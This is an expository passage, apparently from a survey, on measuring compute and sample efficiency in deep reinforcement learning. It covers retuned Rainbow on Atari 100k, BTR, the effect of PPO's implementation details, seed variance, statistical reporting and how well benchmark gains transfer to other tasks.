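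Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, describe replay as a form of planning, meaning that it uses computation to improve an agent without new data. They compare it with the more familiar method, in which an agent learns a model that predicts the next screen and reward, then practises on the model's predictions. If the model were perfect and the agent practised only from situations it had already seen, the practice would be identical to replay, so an imperfect model used in the same way should do no better. In a small maze, an agent using replay and one using a learned model benefited about equally from extra updates.

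Learned models can also make training unstable. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that, with a standard rule for estimating future rewards, the estimates are stable under uniform replay but can grow without limit when the agent trains on a learned model. The model can lead to situations whose values the agent rarely or never updates directly. Those values still change when the agent updates similar situations, so errors can compound. A model also has uses that replay lacks, such as looking ahead from the current position to choose the next action.

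The argument was about SimPLe, a 2019 agent from Google that made Atari 100k popular. SimPLe learned to predict the game's images and practised inside its own predictions, taking at least 800,000 simulated steps for every 6,400 real ones. It did much better than a version of Rainbow that SimPLe's creators had tuned for small amounts of data. The result suggested that learning a model was the key to learning from little experience.

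Van Hasselt and colleagues gave Rainbow the same number of interactions but updated it after every one, four times as often as usual. The agent also started learning earlier, used a smaller network, and counted the actual rewards from the next 20 decisions, instead of three, before estimating the rest. It matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions and ended with a higher score in 17 of the 26 games.

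In *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, Kielak (2020) tested a version of Rainbow that made eight updates per interaction, 32 times the usual rate. It beat SimPLe in exactly half of the games and had a median score of 20.4%, compared with 10.2% for SimPLe and 2.3% for the tuned Rainbow used as a baseline in the SimPLe paper.

The per-game scores in the two papers give these averages after about 100,000 interactions:

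| Agent | Experiences replayed or simulated | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 15.2 million | 37% | 10% |
| Rainbow, van Hasselt and colleagues | 3.2 million | 29% | 16% |
| Rainbow, Kielak | about 20 million | 29% | 20% |

Both retuned versions of Rainbow have a higher median than SimPLe and a lower mean. SimPLe's mean is raised by very high scores in a few games, such as 276% in Krull in van Hasselt and colleagues' table. Whether Rainbow overtook SimPLe or only matched it therefore depends on which average is used. The two papers use slightly different human reference scores, so small differences between the last two rows mean little.

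SimPLe clearly needed the most computation. According to Kielak, it took more than three weeks to train, while his agent finished within 24 hours on eight processor cores. Training on simulated experience gave SimPLe the equivalent of 126 times the usual number of updates, and the model that produced the simulations also had to be trained.

Kielak ran a second test with episodic backward update (EBU), a method that improves on DQN by replaying whole episodes from end to start. With 10 million frames per game, EBU had beaten standard DQN in 20 of 25 games. When Kielak let DQN update after every interaction, EBU won only 14 games. He concludes that most of the recent gains in data efficiency came from extra updates, not from the new methods.

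### Was the retuned Rainbow more efficient in compute?

Kielak also trained Rainbow with its standard settings for longer. This version's median score was below 16% after 1 million interactions and above 50% after 2 million, so it passed the retuned agent's 20.4% somewhere in between. The retuned agent needed only 100,000 interactions to reach that score, which makes it 10 to 20 times as sample-efficient.

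Kielak's version was less compute-efficient than the standard one, despite a tenfold improvement in sample efficiency. The standard version makes one update per four interactions, so it needed between 250,000 and 500,000 updates to reach that score. Kielak's version began learning after 20,000 interactions and made eight updates on each of the remaining 80,000, or 640,000 in total. Both versions have the same network and learn from 32 experiences per update, so the compute efficiency factor is between about 0.4 and 0.8.

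That trade makes sense when experience is scarce, as it is for a physical robot, but it may slow training in a simulator that produces thousands of frames a second.

Van Hasselt and colleagues' version needs much less computation. It learns from 32 experiences per interaction instead of eight, but its network is smaller. By the method used earlier for DQN, its two convolutional layers take about 1.3 million multiply-adds per pass, compared with 7.7 million for the three layers in the standard network. It therefore does less arithmetic per interaction than standard Rainbow, since it processes four times as many experiences with about a sixth of the arithmetic for each. Over a full run, Kielak's agent did roughly thirty to forty times as much arithmetic as van Hasselt and colleagues' agent, with the same mean score and a slightly higher median.

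Extra updates seem to have mattered most in the agent that used less compute. When van Hasselt and colleagues returned to one update every four interactions and kept their other changes, performance fell sharply. The agent also performed significantly worse with one update on 128 experiences every four interactions, which replays as many experiences as four updates on 32. Frequent small updates let the agent act on what it has just learned, so the way an agent uses its compute can matter as much as the amount.

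### Atari 100k after SimPLe

Scores under the same limit have risen a great deal since 2019. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) introduces an agent that learns a model of the game and pays particular attention to the parts of the image that change. It compares the agent with others that learn models:

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 (2023) | 125% | 49% |
| STORM (2023) | 127% | 58% |
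| DIAMOND (2024) | 146% | 37% |
| OC-STORM (2025) | 135% | 44% |
| DyMoDreamer (2025) | 157% | 71% |

SimPLe's median was about 10%, and the best median in this table is seven times as high after the same two hours of play. The mean has risen about fourfold. The mean and median again rank the agents differently, since DIAMOND has the second-highest mean but the lowest median.

The comparison leaves out two prominent families of agents for Atari 100k, so 71% should not be taken as a record. EfficientZero adapts MuZero, DeepMind's agent that searches ahead using a learned model, to small amounts of experience. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") continues the Rainbow line with a larger network and frequent updates. Both do a lot of computation on each frame, which is the mechanism Kielak identified.

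The gains also vary widely from game to game. In Freeway, the agent guides a chicken across a busy road and gets a reward only when the chicken reaches the other side. As *DyMoDreamer* explains, an agent that acts at random will almost certainly never earn a reward within the limit, so it has nothing to learn from. DreamerV3 and STORM scored 0, and DyMoDreamer scored 6.4, helped by taking a fixed share of its actions at random. Van Hasselt and colleagues' retuned Rainbow had scored 27.9 in 2019, close to the human score of about 30.

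Rainbow remains competitive in other games too. *NASDAQ* (2026) compares its new agent with an improved Rainbow under the same limit. The new agent scored higher in Boxing, 75 points to 28, but the improved Rainbow scored higher in Battle Zone, 12,422 points to 4,880.

These results show that agents can now learn much more from two hours of play. They are weak evidence about how much compute that learning requires, because Atari 100k does not limit computation. An entrant can replay each experience eight times as often, or double the size of the network, and often get a better score. To measure algorithmic progress with these scores, researchers would need to publish the operation count next to each one, or retrain the older agents with the larger compute budgets of the newer ones.

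### What can one desktop computer train?

A limit on hours gives designers the opposite incentive. When the emulator is fast and the graphics card is slow, an agent does better by collecting more frames and training less on each.

Daley and Amato's faster DQN program, described earlier, cut a run from 25 hours to 9 with the same graphics card and the same amount of computation. The gain came entirely from better use of the hardware, not from newer chips or a more efficient learning rule.

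Schmidt and Schmied changed both the program and the agent. Their version of Rainbow trained on 10 million frames instead of 200 million and took 7.5 hours per game on one graphics card. Its median score was close to the original's. The comparison may slightly favor the original, because each version's reported score came from the best of the copies saved every million frames, and longer training gave the original many more chances at a lucky score. When Schmidt and Schmied tested twice as many copies of their agent, its apparent performance rose by about 10%.

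They trained on larger batches and did part of the arithmetic at lower precision, changes that only make better use of the chip. Other changes affect what the agent learns from each frame. They raised the learning rate and used spectral normalization, which keeps training stable by limiting how much each layer can amplify its input. They also dropped the distributional learning introduced by C51, which had been essential to the original only in runs longer than about 40 million frames.

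The network change matters most for a compute count. Schmidt and Schmied replaced Rainbow's three convolutional layers with a wide version of the network from IMPALA, a 2018 DeepMind agent, and found that the new network learned much faster, both per frame and per hour. With the standard IMPALA layout at double width, a forward pass takes about 200 million multiply-adds, roughly 22 times as many as with DQN's network.

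The new agent replayed each experience about as often as the original did. After every 64 interactions, it made two updates on 256 experiences each, an average of eight experiences per interaction. So it learned from a twentieth as many experiences but used about twenty times as much compute on each. These differences nearly cancel, and both agents used roughly 3 to 4 × 10^16 FLOP per game in training. The 20-fold gain in sample efficiency therefore corresponds to an efficiency factor of about 1.

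The shorter training time still benefits anyone with a single graphics card. The original's small network and small batches leave much of the card idle. The agent does about the same amount of arithmetic, but it uses a large network and large batches, which the card can process much faster.

In *Beyond The Rainbow*, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2025) kept the 200-million-frame limit and aimed for the best score a high-end desktop computer could reach. Their agent, BTR, trains on a game in under 12 hours, compared with the 35 hours they give for Rainbow. They report that BTR's interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) across 60 games is 7.4 times the human reference, while Rainbow's is 1.9 times. BTR matches or beats the reference in 52 games.

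BTR makes six changes to Rainbow. One is purely for speed. BTR plays 64 copies of the game at once and makes one update on 256 experiences each time all the copies have advanced one step. Two are newer learning rules. Implicit quantile networks give a more flexible estimate of the distribution of rewards, and Munchausen learning adds a bonus to the reward that depends on how strongly the agent already prefers the action it took. The other three are the wide IMPALA network, a pooling layer at its end and spectral normalization.

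Clark and colleagues removed BTR's components one at a time on a subset of five games, and the network had by far the largest effect. Rainbow with the IMPALA network but without BTR's other changes scored 6.3 on these games, and full BTR scored 7.7. Most of the gain over the original Rainbow probably comes from the larger network. The newer learning rules mattered less overall but helped in games that require precise actions.

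BTR's shorter training time hides a large increase in arithmetic. It learns from four experiences per interaction, half as many as Rainbow, but each costs about twenty times as much. The total comes to about ten times Rainbow's:

| Agent | Frames per game | Hours per game | Experiences replayed | Approximate FLOP per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Daley and Amato | 200 million | 9 | 400 million | 3 × 10^16 |
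| Rainbow, as timed by Clark and colleagues | 200 million | 35 | 400 million | 4 × 10^16 |
| Rainbow, Schmidt and Schmied | 10 million | 7.5 | 20 million | 3–4 × 10^16 |
| BTR | 200 million | under 12 | 200 million | 3–4 × 10^17 |

The FLOP figures are estimates from the layer sizes and cover only the neural network. They are accurate enough to show that hours are a poor substitute for counting operations, because BTR does about ten times as much arithmetic as Rainbow in a third of the time.

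BTR ends far above Rainbow, so its efficiency factor depends on when it first reached Rainbow's final score. In about its first 20 million frames, BTR uses as much compute as Rainbow's whole run. If it passes Rainbow's final score before then, it is more compute-efficient as well as faster. That is plausible, since Schmidt and Schmied's agent came close to Rainbow's median after 10 million frames with a similar network and twice as many updates per frame. If BTR needed a similar number of frames, its efficiency factor would be closer to 2 than to the fourfold gap in final scores.

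Newer chips and better programs account for much of what a desktop can now do. Schmidt and Schmied's agent averaged a little over 10^12 FLOP per second. BTR averaged about 8 × 10^12 with a similar network, and a difference in learning rules can't explain that gap. Newer chips and better programs have also sped up Rainbow. Clark and colleagues cite an estimate that a full evaluation of Rainbow took 34,200 hours of graphics-card time. If that covers five runs on each of 57 games, each run took 120 hours. They give 35 hours for the same agent, less than a third of that time.

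The choice of limit has clearly influenced how researchers design agents. Kielak made eight updates per interaction to save frames. Clark and colleagues wanted to save hours, so they made one update for every 64 interactions, a rate 512 times lower, even though they cite evidence that more frequent updates improve performance. Neither group was trying to minimise the number of operations, so the winning design under either limit is not necessarily the most efficient in compute.

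Faster simulators further reduce the time needed to generate frames. *JAXtari* (2026) provides a version of the Atari games that runs on the same graphics card as the agent. Each experiment used at most one A100, a data-centre card from 2020, and the main training curves for PPO took 180 hours of card time in total. When frames can be generated this quickly, a limit of 200 million frames is no longer much of a guide to the compute needed for training, which depends mostly on the number of updates and the size of the network.

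## How much of a measured gain is tuning, chance or hindsight?

In one carefully studied case, at least about four-fifths of a popular method's advantage over its predecessor came from details of its code that the older method could also have used. A measured gain can also come from a lucky training run, or from not counting the compute used to find the final design. Each of these errors can be as large as a real gain in efficiency.

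### The details behind PPO's advantage

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared PPO with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), the 2015 method that PPO refined. Both methods use recent play to estimate which actions turned out better than expected, and make those actions more likely. The estimates are reliable only for policies close to the current one, so each update has to be small. TRPO limits how far the action probabilities can move on average. PPO uses clipping, which takes less computation and removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% in one update.

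Researchers generally credited clipping with PPO's higher scores. But the standard PPO program also contains nine other changes that the original paper hardly mentions or leaves out. For example, it rescales rewards and observations, starts the network from specially scaled random weights and sometimes lowers the learning rate during training. Most of these work with any similar method, so Engstrom and colleagues could add them to TRPO and remove them from PPO. They trained at least 80 agents for each average in this table, on three simulated bodies that learn to move:

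| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison, full PPO against plain TRPO, gives PPO a lead of 470 points on Hopper. The lead is 47 points when both methods have the implementation details and 99 when neither does. Averaged over the two orders in which the changes could be made, as in the racing example, the method accounts for 73 points of the gain and the details for 397, or 84%. On Walker2d, the details account for 81%. On Humanoid, they account for more than the whole gain, because TRPO with the details beats full PPO.

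Engstrom and colleagues found that when both methods used the same implementation details, TRPO scored 224 points more than PPO on Humanoid and 242 fewer on Walker2d. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either case, so the choice of method does matter on these tasks, though neither method is consistently better. These results don't quite support their conclusion that the core method makes no significant difference once the details are the same.

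Even this experiment did not tune every method equally. For PPO, Engstrom and colleagues copied the implementation details from OpenAI's code and searched over a few settings, such as the learning rate. For the improved TRPO and a version of PPO without clipping, they also searched over which details to include. This wider search may have helped the improved TRPO win on Humanoid. Despite the wider search, PPO without clipping scored 425 points less than full PPO on Walker2d, well outside the confidence intervals, though *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites it as indistinguishable from full PPO.

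The experiment also compared only rewards. TRPO needs more computation than PPO to choose each update, so PPO may have a real compute advantage that these scores don't measure.

Implementation details can be part of real progress. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that "the implementation is part of the algorithm". If researchers discovered a useful detail between 2015 and 2017, a comparison of the best agents of those years should include it, but the gain should not be credited to clipping. Some details, however, were already common before TRPO. Researchers in image recognition, for example, routinely lowered the learning rate during training. When only the new agent benefits from a technique that was available to both, the difference it makes is due to unequal tuning.

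### Giving the old method a fair chance

The choice of program for the old method can matter even more. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran three published versions of TRPO with the same settings on HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal. After two million steps, the original version averaged 1,939 points, a second version 834 and OpenAI's version 205. PPO averaged 2,201 in the same test, so it looks 14% better than the original TRPO and more than ten times better than OpenAI's version, which was the baseline in the PPO paper. OpenAI's version scored highest of the three on Hopper, so it was not simply broken.

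Old settings can also fail when a researcher gives an old method a larger budget. PPO averaged 2,790 points on Hopper with a small network and 61 with a larger one. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the larger network needed a different learning rate or clipping range. A researcher who extends an old method's scaling curve by enlarging only its network could therefore make the method look much worse than it is.

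A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of tuning runs, at the compute level of the final test and over a similarly broad range of settings. The researcher then retrains the chosen versions with new random seeds, because the best result in a search is partly luck. In the racing example, the efficiency factor at 400 points was 10 and the doubling time was 11 months. If retuning cut the old method's compute requirement from 10^18 to 4 × 10^17 FLOP, the factor would fall to 4 and the doubling time would rise to 18 months.

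Henderson and colleagues recommend at least tuning a baseline until it matches its originally published score. This catches faulty programs, but it doesn't help if the baseline's creators tuned it for a different budget. Rainbow, for example, learned much faster under Atari 100k's limit once researchers retuned it. Giving each method the same number of tuning trials can also be unfair, because a method with three settings is easier to tune than one with fifteen, and a new method's default settings already reflect its creators' experiments. Henderson and colleagues therefore suggest developing methods that adjust their own settings.

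### Lucky runs

Agents trained with identical settings can end up with very different scores, because chance affects their initial weights, the actions they try and often the environment. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, and divided the runs into two groups of five. A standard test found a statistically significant difference between the groups' average learning curves (p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some will always look far apart, so the p-value shouldn't be taken literally. But a researcher who runs two methods five times each could easily see a gap like this and wrongly conclude that one method is better.

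Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and another standard method, SAC, 100 times each on 59 control tasks. The scores often fell into two clusters or had a long tail on one side. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of PPO runs failed. Results varied much less in their experiments with supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. There, the middle 90% of runs never spanned more than 5% of the possible range. Chance is therefore probably a smaller problem for the AlexNet trend than for comparisons between game-playing agents.

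A small example shows how luck can look like a saving in compute. Suppose half of a method's runs reach a target within 10 × 10^17 FLOP, and one in ten reaches it within 4 × 10^17. One team publishes a typical run, which takes 10 × 10^17. A year later, a second team trains the same method several times and reports only the fastest run. If that run takes 4 × 10^17, the efficiency factor is 2.5 and the doubling time is nine months, although the method hasn't changed. The chance of getting at least one run that fast is 1 − 0.9^n for n runs:

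| Runs tried | Chance that the best needs at most 4 × 10^17 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

The other runs use compute too. If the team stops every run at a compute budget c, and a share p of runs succeed within it, each success takes about c/p of compute on average. Here that is 40 × 10^17 FLOP, four times what the typical run uses. Restarting often would save compute only if more than 40% of runs succeeded within the smaller budget.

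Henderson and colleagues note that it was not uncommon for researchers to report only the best few of several runs. A related practice is to report the highest score an agent reached at any point in training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues applied the scoring procedure of CURL, a newer Atari agent, to van Hasselt and colleagues' retuned Rainbow. Rainbow's scores rose far above CURL's published ones. When they scored both agents the same way, Rainbow was probably better.

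Agarwal and colleagues trained five Atari 100k agents 100 times each on all 26 games, whereas most earlier papers had used three or five runs. Of the two retuned versions of Rainbow, Kielak's had the higher published median, but these results suggest that van Hasselt and colleagues' may be better. Two experiments with the same agent could produce medians 20% apart even with 100 runs in each. With few runs, the median can also be consistently too high or too low. For one agent, the average difference between the medians from five runs and from 100 was more than a third of its lead over a rival.

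Similar doubts apply to the 200-million-frame results behind the Atari trends. Agarwal and colleagues found that the results of C51, one of Dorner's four targets, overlapped considerably with those of DQN trained with Adam, a different rule for updating the network, although C51 is widely considered much better than DQN. A good part of the apparent progress from DQN to C51 may therefore have come from the update rule, though overlapping intervals don't prove that the agents are equally good.

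### How to report an uncertain result

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval instead of a single number. To calculate one, a researcher draws runs at random from the existing runs on each game, allowing repeats, and recalculates the overall score. The researcher does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. This works reasonably well with ten runs per game, but with three the interval tends to be too narrow.

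*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* also prefers the interquartile mean, which is the mean of the middle half of all runs pooled across games, to the median. Unlike the median, it drops when an agent fails in nearly half the games, and it needs fewer runs to detect a given improvement. However, it can hide unreliability. On the pendulum task, where 30 of 100 PPO runs failed, it would discard 25 of the failures and leave only five among the 50 runs it averages.

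A confidence interval can also hide unreliability. Tanaka and Mahmood point out that it describes uncertainty about the average, so it shrinks as researchers add runs, even though the runs still vary as much as before. Someone who can do only one training run needs to know how likely it is to succeed, which the interval doesn't measure.

A fixed-target measure can require a stated share of runs, such as 80%, to reach the target. The efficiency factor is the compute at which 80% of the old method's runs have succeeded, divided by the same figure for the new method. One fast run can't decide the outcome, and runs that never reach the target still count. Agarwal and colleagues' score distributions plot the share of runs above each score, so they show what share reached the target at a fixed budget.

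Verifying such a claim takes many runs. If five out of five runs succeed, we can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is above about 55%. Showing that it is above 80% takes at least 14 runs, even if all of them succeed. The DQN milestone described earlier requires five runs per game, which is too few to establish reliability on any one game, but its 245 runs together give a much better estimate of the overall score.

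### When does the cost of the search matter?

Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four of PPO's implementation details. For each combination, they trained agents with five random seeds at every learning rate in a grid. Even if they had already known the best learning rate, they would have needed 80 agents per task, while someone who adopts the best combination today has to train only one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites a much larger search, in which Andrychowicz and colleagues used 250,000 agents to find out which design choices matter in methods like PPO.

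Another laboratory can copy the settings from a published recipe without repeating the search that found them, so the final run is the right basis for estimating how much compute others would need to train the same agent. It is also the right basis for a compute-limited milestone, provided the claim is about what a finished method can do.

Leaving out the search can be a serious error when estimating the resources needed to discover a method, because a laboratory developing the next one also has to run the experiments that fail. For example, the compute figure for Dota 2's Rerun leaves out the ten-month run that led to its design.

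A search saves compute overall only if its result is used in enough training runs. If the search uses D units of compute and reduces the compute per run from C_old to C_new, the savings match the compute used by the search after D / (C_old − C_new) runs. For example, if the old method needs 10 units per run, the new one needs 2, and the search used 200, this takes 25 runs. A widely used method like PPO can reach that number quickly, but the search would not save compute for an agent that is trained only once.

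### Can researchers afford better comparisons?

In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue that rigorous benchmarking often takes too much computation to be practical. They tested eight methods on 14 small tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and ran each method about 334,000 times on each task. The total of more than 37 million runs was enough to treat the results as the true distribution of scores. They then drew smaller samples from these results to see how often a researcher with fewer runs would be misled.

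Jordan and colleagues found that, with all tasks weighted equally, standard 95% confidence intervals missed the true value too often unless each method was run at least 100 times on each task, although a caption in their paper gives 50. Well-known papers often use one, three or five runs. Jordan and colleagues estimate that reliable numbers would take at least 20 to 50 times as much compute. If the task weights are instead chosen so that they don't favour any one method, identifying the best method could take 1,000 runs or more, unless one method is best on every task.

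Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games would take over 1,000 days on one graphics card. At that rate, 100 runs per game would take over 50 years. Daley and Amato's faster DQN takes nine hours per run, but 100 runs on each of 50 games would still take one card about five years.

Large gains take far fewer runs to detect, however. Jordan and colleagues were ranking several methods, some similar in strength, while a fixed-compute benchmark may be used to detect an eightfold saving. If the compute needed to reach a target varies as much as in the example above and follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, three or four runs per method would usually be enough to detect an eightfold gain. A twofold gain would take about 17, and a 1.25-fold gain about 160. KataGo's ablations measured factors between 1.25 and 1.65, which would be very hard to establish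 with this much noise, though training in Go may be less variable.

Jordan and colleagues want researchers to rely less on benchmarks and do more experiments that explain why a method works. They surveyed 144 non-theoretical reinforcement-learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that 91% compared methods' performance but only 35% included explanatory experiments. These experiments can take little compute and can show which idea was responsible for an improvement. But they can't replace benchmarks for measuring the rate of progress, because knowing why a method is better doesn't show how much compute it saves.

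Sharing results can reduce the number of training runs each researcher needs to do. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) describes a public collection of nearly 25,000 runs, totalling 72,000 hours. The records include the settings, software versions, random seeds, learning curves and elapsed time. With records like these, researchers can find when each run first reached a target and what share of runs never did, without reading values off published plots as Dorner did. They can also estimate the number of operations from the settings, as in the DQN example.

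Researchers can also reuse old runs as baselines. Huang and colleagues tested a change to PPO's value estimates by training three new agents on each of 15 tasks and comparing them with stored runs of the standard version. The changed version did worse on Atari games and about as well on the other tasks. Reusing the baseline roughly halved the work, but three runs per task is still very few.

The collection has other limits. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that different software libraries evaluate agents in different ways, and that the collection has no proper system for tracking versions of runs. The record of a finished run also doesn't show how many other settings its creator tried first. Stored runs can't show how well an old method would have done if tuned for a new budget, so someone has to train it again to find out.

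## Do gains on one benchmark carry over to other tasks and larger budgets?

Methods that do well on one benchmark often work on others, but the amount of compute they save can be very different. The agent DreamerV3 learned over 150 tasks with the same settings. Yet two methods that did well on a simulated hopping robot earned no reward on a slightly different version of it. Savings also depend on the size of the training budget. In language models, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers saved far more compute at demanding performance targets than at easy ones.

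### From one task to progress in general

A single task with a fixed budget takes little compute to run, and other groups can repeat the runs to check whether an agent reached the target. But few people need an agent that plays Breakout. Researchers use the game as a stand-in for a wider class of problems. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, contrast this with an engineer who trains a controller in a simulator of one robot. The engineer cares about that task itself, so an efficiency gain on it is useful even if it doesn't carry over to other tasks.

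Voelcker and colleagues borrow five requirements for a benchmark from performance engineering, the study of how fast computer systems run. A benchmark should be relevant, reproducible, fair, verifiable and easy to use. Careful rules help with the last four, but they can make a benchmark less relevant. The DQN milestone proposed earlier fixes the games, the emulator, the maximum number of frames and the final test. Each rule makes the result easier to check but also more specific to those conditions.

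If an agent meets that milestone, we would still have to assume three things to conclude that reinforcement learning in general has become a hundred times as efficient. The methods that saved compute must work on other tasks, Atari games must be typical of the tasks we care about, and a saving at 3 × 10^14 FLOP must also appear in much larger runs.

### Two versions of one hopping robot

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. It appears in two popular collections of tasks, OpenAI's Gym and DeepMind's Control Suite. In the Gym version, the agent earns reward for staying upright and moving forward, and the episode ends when the robot falls. DeepMind's robot has one more joint, and its reward is between 0 and 1 per step. After a fall, the episode continues to its full 1,000 steps, and the agent earns no reward while the robot is on the ground.

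Voelcker and colleagues asked whether a method that can learn one version can also learn the other. They trained new agents on each version, with 30 random seeds per method and the settings each method's creators recommended. Of the three methods, SAC learns from experience without predicting what the environment will do, while MBPO and ALM learn a model of the environment.

On the Gym version of Hopper, MBPO and ALM did as well as SAC or better. On DeepMind's version, SAC did poorly, and MBPO and ALM earned no reward. If ALM is the new method and SAC the old one, a fixed-target measure would show ALM at least matching SAC on Gym's Hopper. It would give no efficiency factor for ALM on DeepMind's version, because ALM never reached any useful target there.

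The rule that ends an episode after a fall may explain much of MBPO's failure, but it can't fully explain ALM's. The rule keeps an agent from wasting practice time on the ground. When Voelcker and colleagues removed it from the Gym version, MBPO had trouble, but SAC and ALM learned about as well as before.

They also tried DIAYN, a method that uses no reward and learns behaviours that are easy to tell apart. In the original Gym experiments, the robot learned various ways of moving, but on DeepMind's version it learned to lie in different positions. Still poses are the easiest behaviours to distinguish, and nothing in that version stops the robot from settling into one. A researcher who had tried only DeepMind's version would have had a much lower opinion of the method.

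This small study covers only one robot, and the comparison favours Gym because every method had published results on the Gym version and the settings came from there. Moderate retuning did not fix the poor results of MBPO or ALM on DeepMind's version, but a longer search might have. Learning a model can still work on that version, since another model-learning method, TD-MPC2, does well on it. The study shows that the ranking of particular implementations can reverse between two tasks that most researchers would describe in the same words. Rankings seem more stable in image recognition. Voelcker and colleagues cite a study by Recht and colleagues in which image classifiers kept their ranking on a new version of ImageNet.

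The reversal also limits what we can conclude from Dorner's trends. He found that sample efficiency on Hopper doubled every 8 months for a target of 3,000 points. Scores on DeepMind's version cannot exceed 1,000, so that rate describes the Gym version and may not hold for DeepMind's.

### One agent for 150 tasks

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) report much better transfer in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. Their agent, DreamerV3, used the same settings to learn over 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari and Procgen games, robot control and Minecraft. It learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without recordings of human play, while no team in the 2019 and 2020 MineRL contests managed this even with recordings. Those contests also had an 8-million-frame limit that did not apply to DreamerV3, so the comparison is weak evidence about efficiency.

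Dreamer trains three networks. Its world model predicts what will happen after each action, a second network estimates how much reward will follow, and a third chooses actions. The second and third learn largely from sequences that the world model generates.

Fixed settings usually fail across domains because the numbers an agent has to handle differ so much. A game may pay 1 point for a success or 10,000. Dreamer reduces this difference by predicting a compressed version of each reward x:

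symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

A reward of 10 becomes 2.4 and a reward of 10,000 becomes 9.2, so a thousandfold difference shrinks to about fourfold. When Dreamer chooses actions, it also divides its estimates of future reward by their typical range, which keeps the incentive to explore similarly strong in every game. It doesn't scale up small estimates, because that would mostly amplify noise in tasks that rarely give any reward.

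Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer with specialised methods and with PPO. As with Dreamer, they used one group of settings for PPO, chosen for the best performance across domains, which avoids much of the unequal tuning described in the previous section. However, they knew these domains while developing Dreamer. They report that they tried several other ways to balance reward and exploration but found no settings for them that were stable across domains. The results on the 150 tasks therefore show that one design can suit many known tasks, but are weaker evidence about unknown ones. Voelcker and colleagues took settings from one version of Hopper and tried them on another. That difference may explain part of the gap between the two results.

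Dreamer's success across tasks also doesn't show that it saves compute on them. Every Dreamer agent trained on a single A100, but using one card doesn't limit the hours of training. An A100 can do up to about 3 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so each day of training allows up to 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP, nearly 900 times what DQN used on a game. Dreamer probably also does far more arithmetic per frame than PPO, since it trains a world model and practises inside it. Hafner and colleagues found that larger versions scored higher and needed less experience, but as with the retuned versions of Rainbow, needing less experience doesn't necessarily mean using less compute.

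Averages over many tasks can also hide failures, such as DreamerV3's score of 0 in Freeway on Atari 100k.

### A learning rule found by machine

A stricter test is to develop a method on some tasks and then apply it, unchanged, to others. Google DeepMind did this with DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in December 2025. DiscoRL automatically searches for the rule that turns experience into changes to the network, a rule that people write themselves in most reinforcement learning. Many agents train with a candidate rule, and the program calculates how changing the rule would have improved their results.

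According to Google DeepMind's *disco rl* page, the researchers found one rule, Disco57, using the 57 standard Atari games. They then tested it on Procgen and on DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks, neither of which was used in the search. The agents still had to learn each new task, but they used the rule found on Atari. Google DeepMind reports results that beat or compete with the best existing methods on several benchmarks. The rule also worked on Crafter and on NetHack, a complicated dungeon game, according to paper notes on *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026).

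According to the same notes, Disco57 has an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari, nearly 14 times the human reference and higher than any rule designed by people. This headline score is the least informative about transfer, because the search that discovered the rule used the same games. It also can't be compared directly with BTR's 7.4 without counting the operations used for both.

A second rule, Disco103, came from a wider set of environments and performed even better, which is good evidence that searching over more varied environments helps. That set included Procgen, so Procgen is not an unseen test for Disco103.

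The search for the Disco57 learning rule was so demanding that Google DeepMind had to use lower-precision arithmetic and several ways of saving memory. A rule that works on many tasks can be used in more later runs, so it can save more compute in total to offset what the search used. But competitive scores on Procgen don't show that Disco57 saves as much compute there as it does on Atari. To show that, researchers would have to measure how much compute the old and new rules each need to reach the same score in each domain.

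The two savings might differ because some techniques only help on particular tasks. In KataGo, techniques that Wu considers general account for a factor of about 3.6, and Go-specific ones, which would be useless in Atari, account for another factor of 2.6.

Even a general technique may save less compute in a program that already has a similar one. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from several improvements to language models separately and multiplied them to get a factor of 21.7, but combining the improvements in one model gave a factor of only 7.9. A laboratory that adds these techniques to a system that already has some of them should therefore not expect the full published factor from each.

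### Are popular tasks typical?

Hernandez and Brown concede that all the tasks they measured had received a lot of effort or compute from researchers, and that people generally agreed progress on them had been large. They expect similar rates of progress on other tasks with both features, though they are less confident about extending this across image recognition, language and games. They leave the question open for tasks that lack either feature, such as certain kinds of reasoning at the time.

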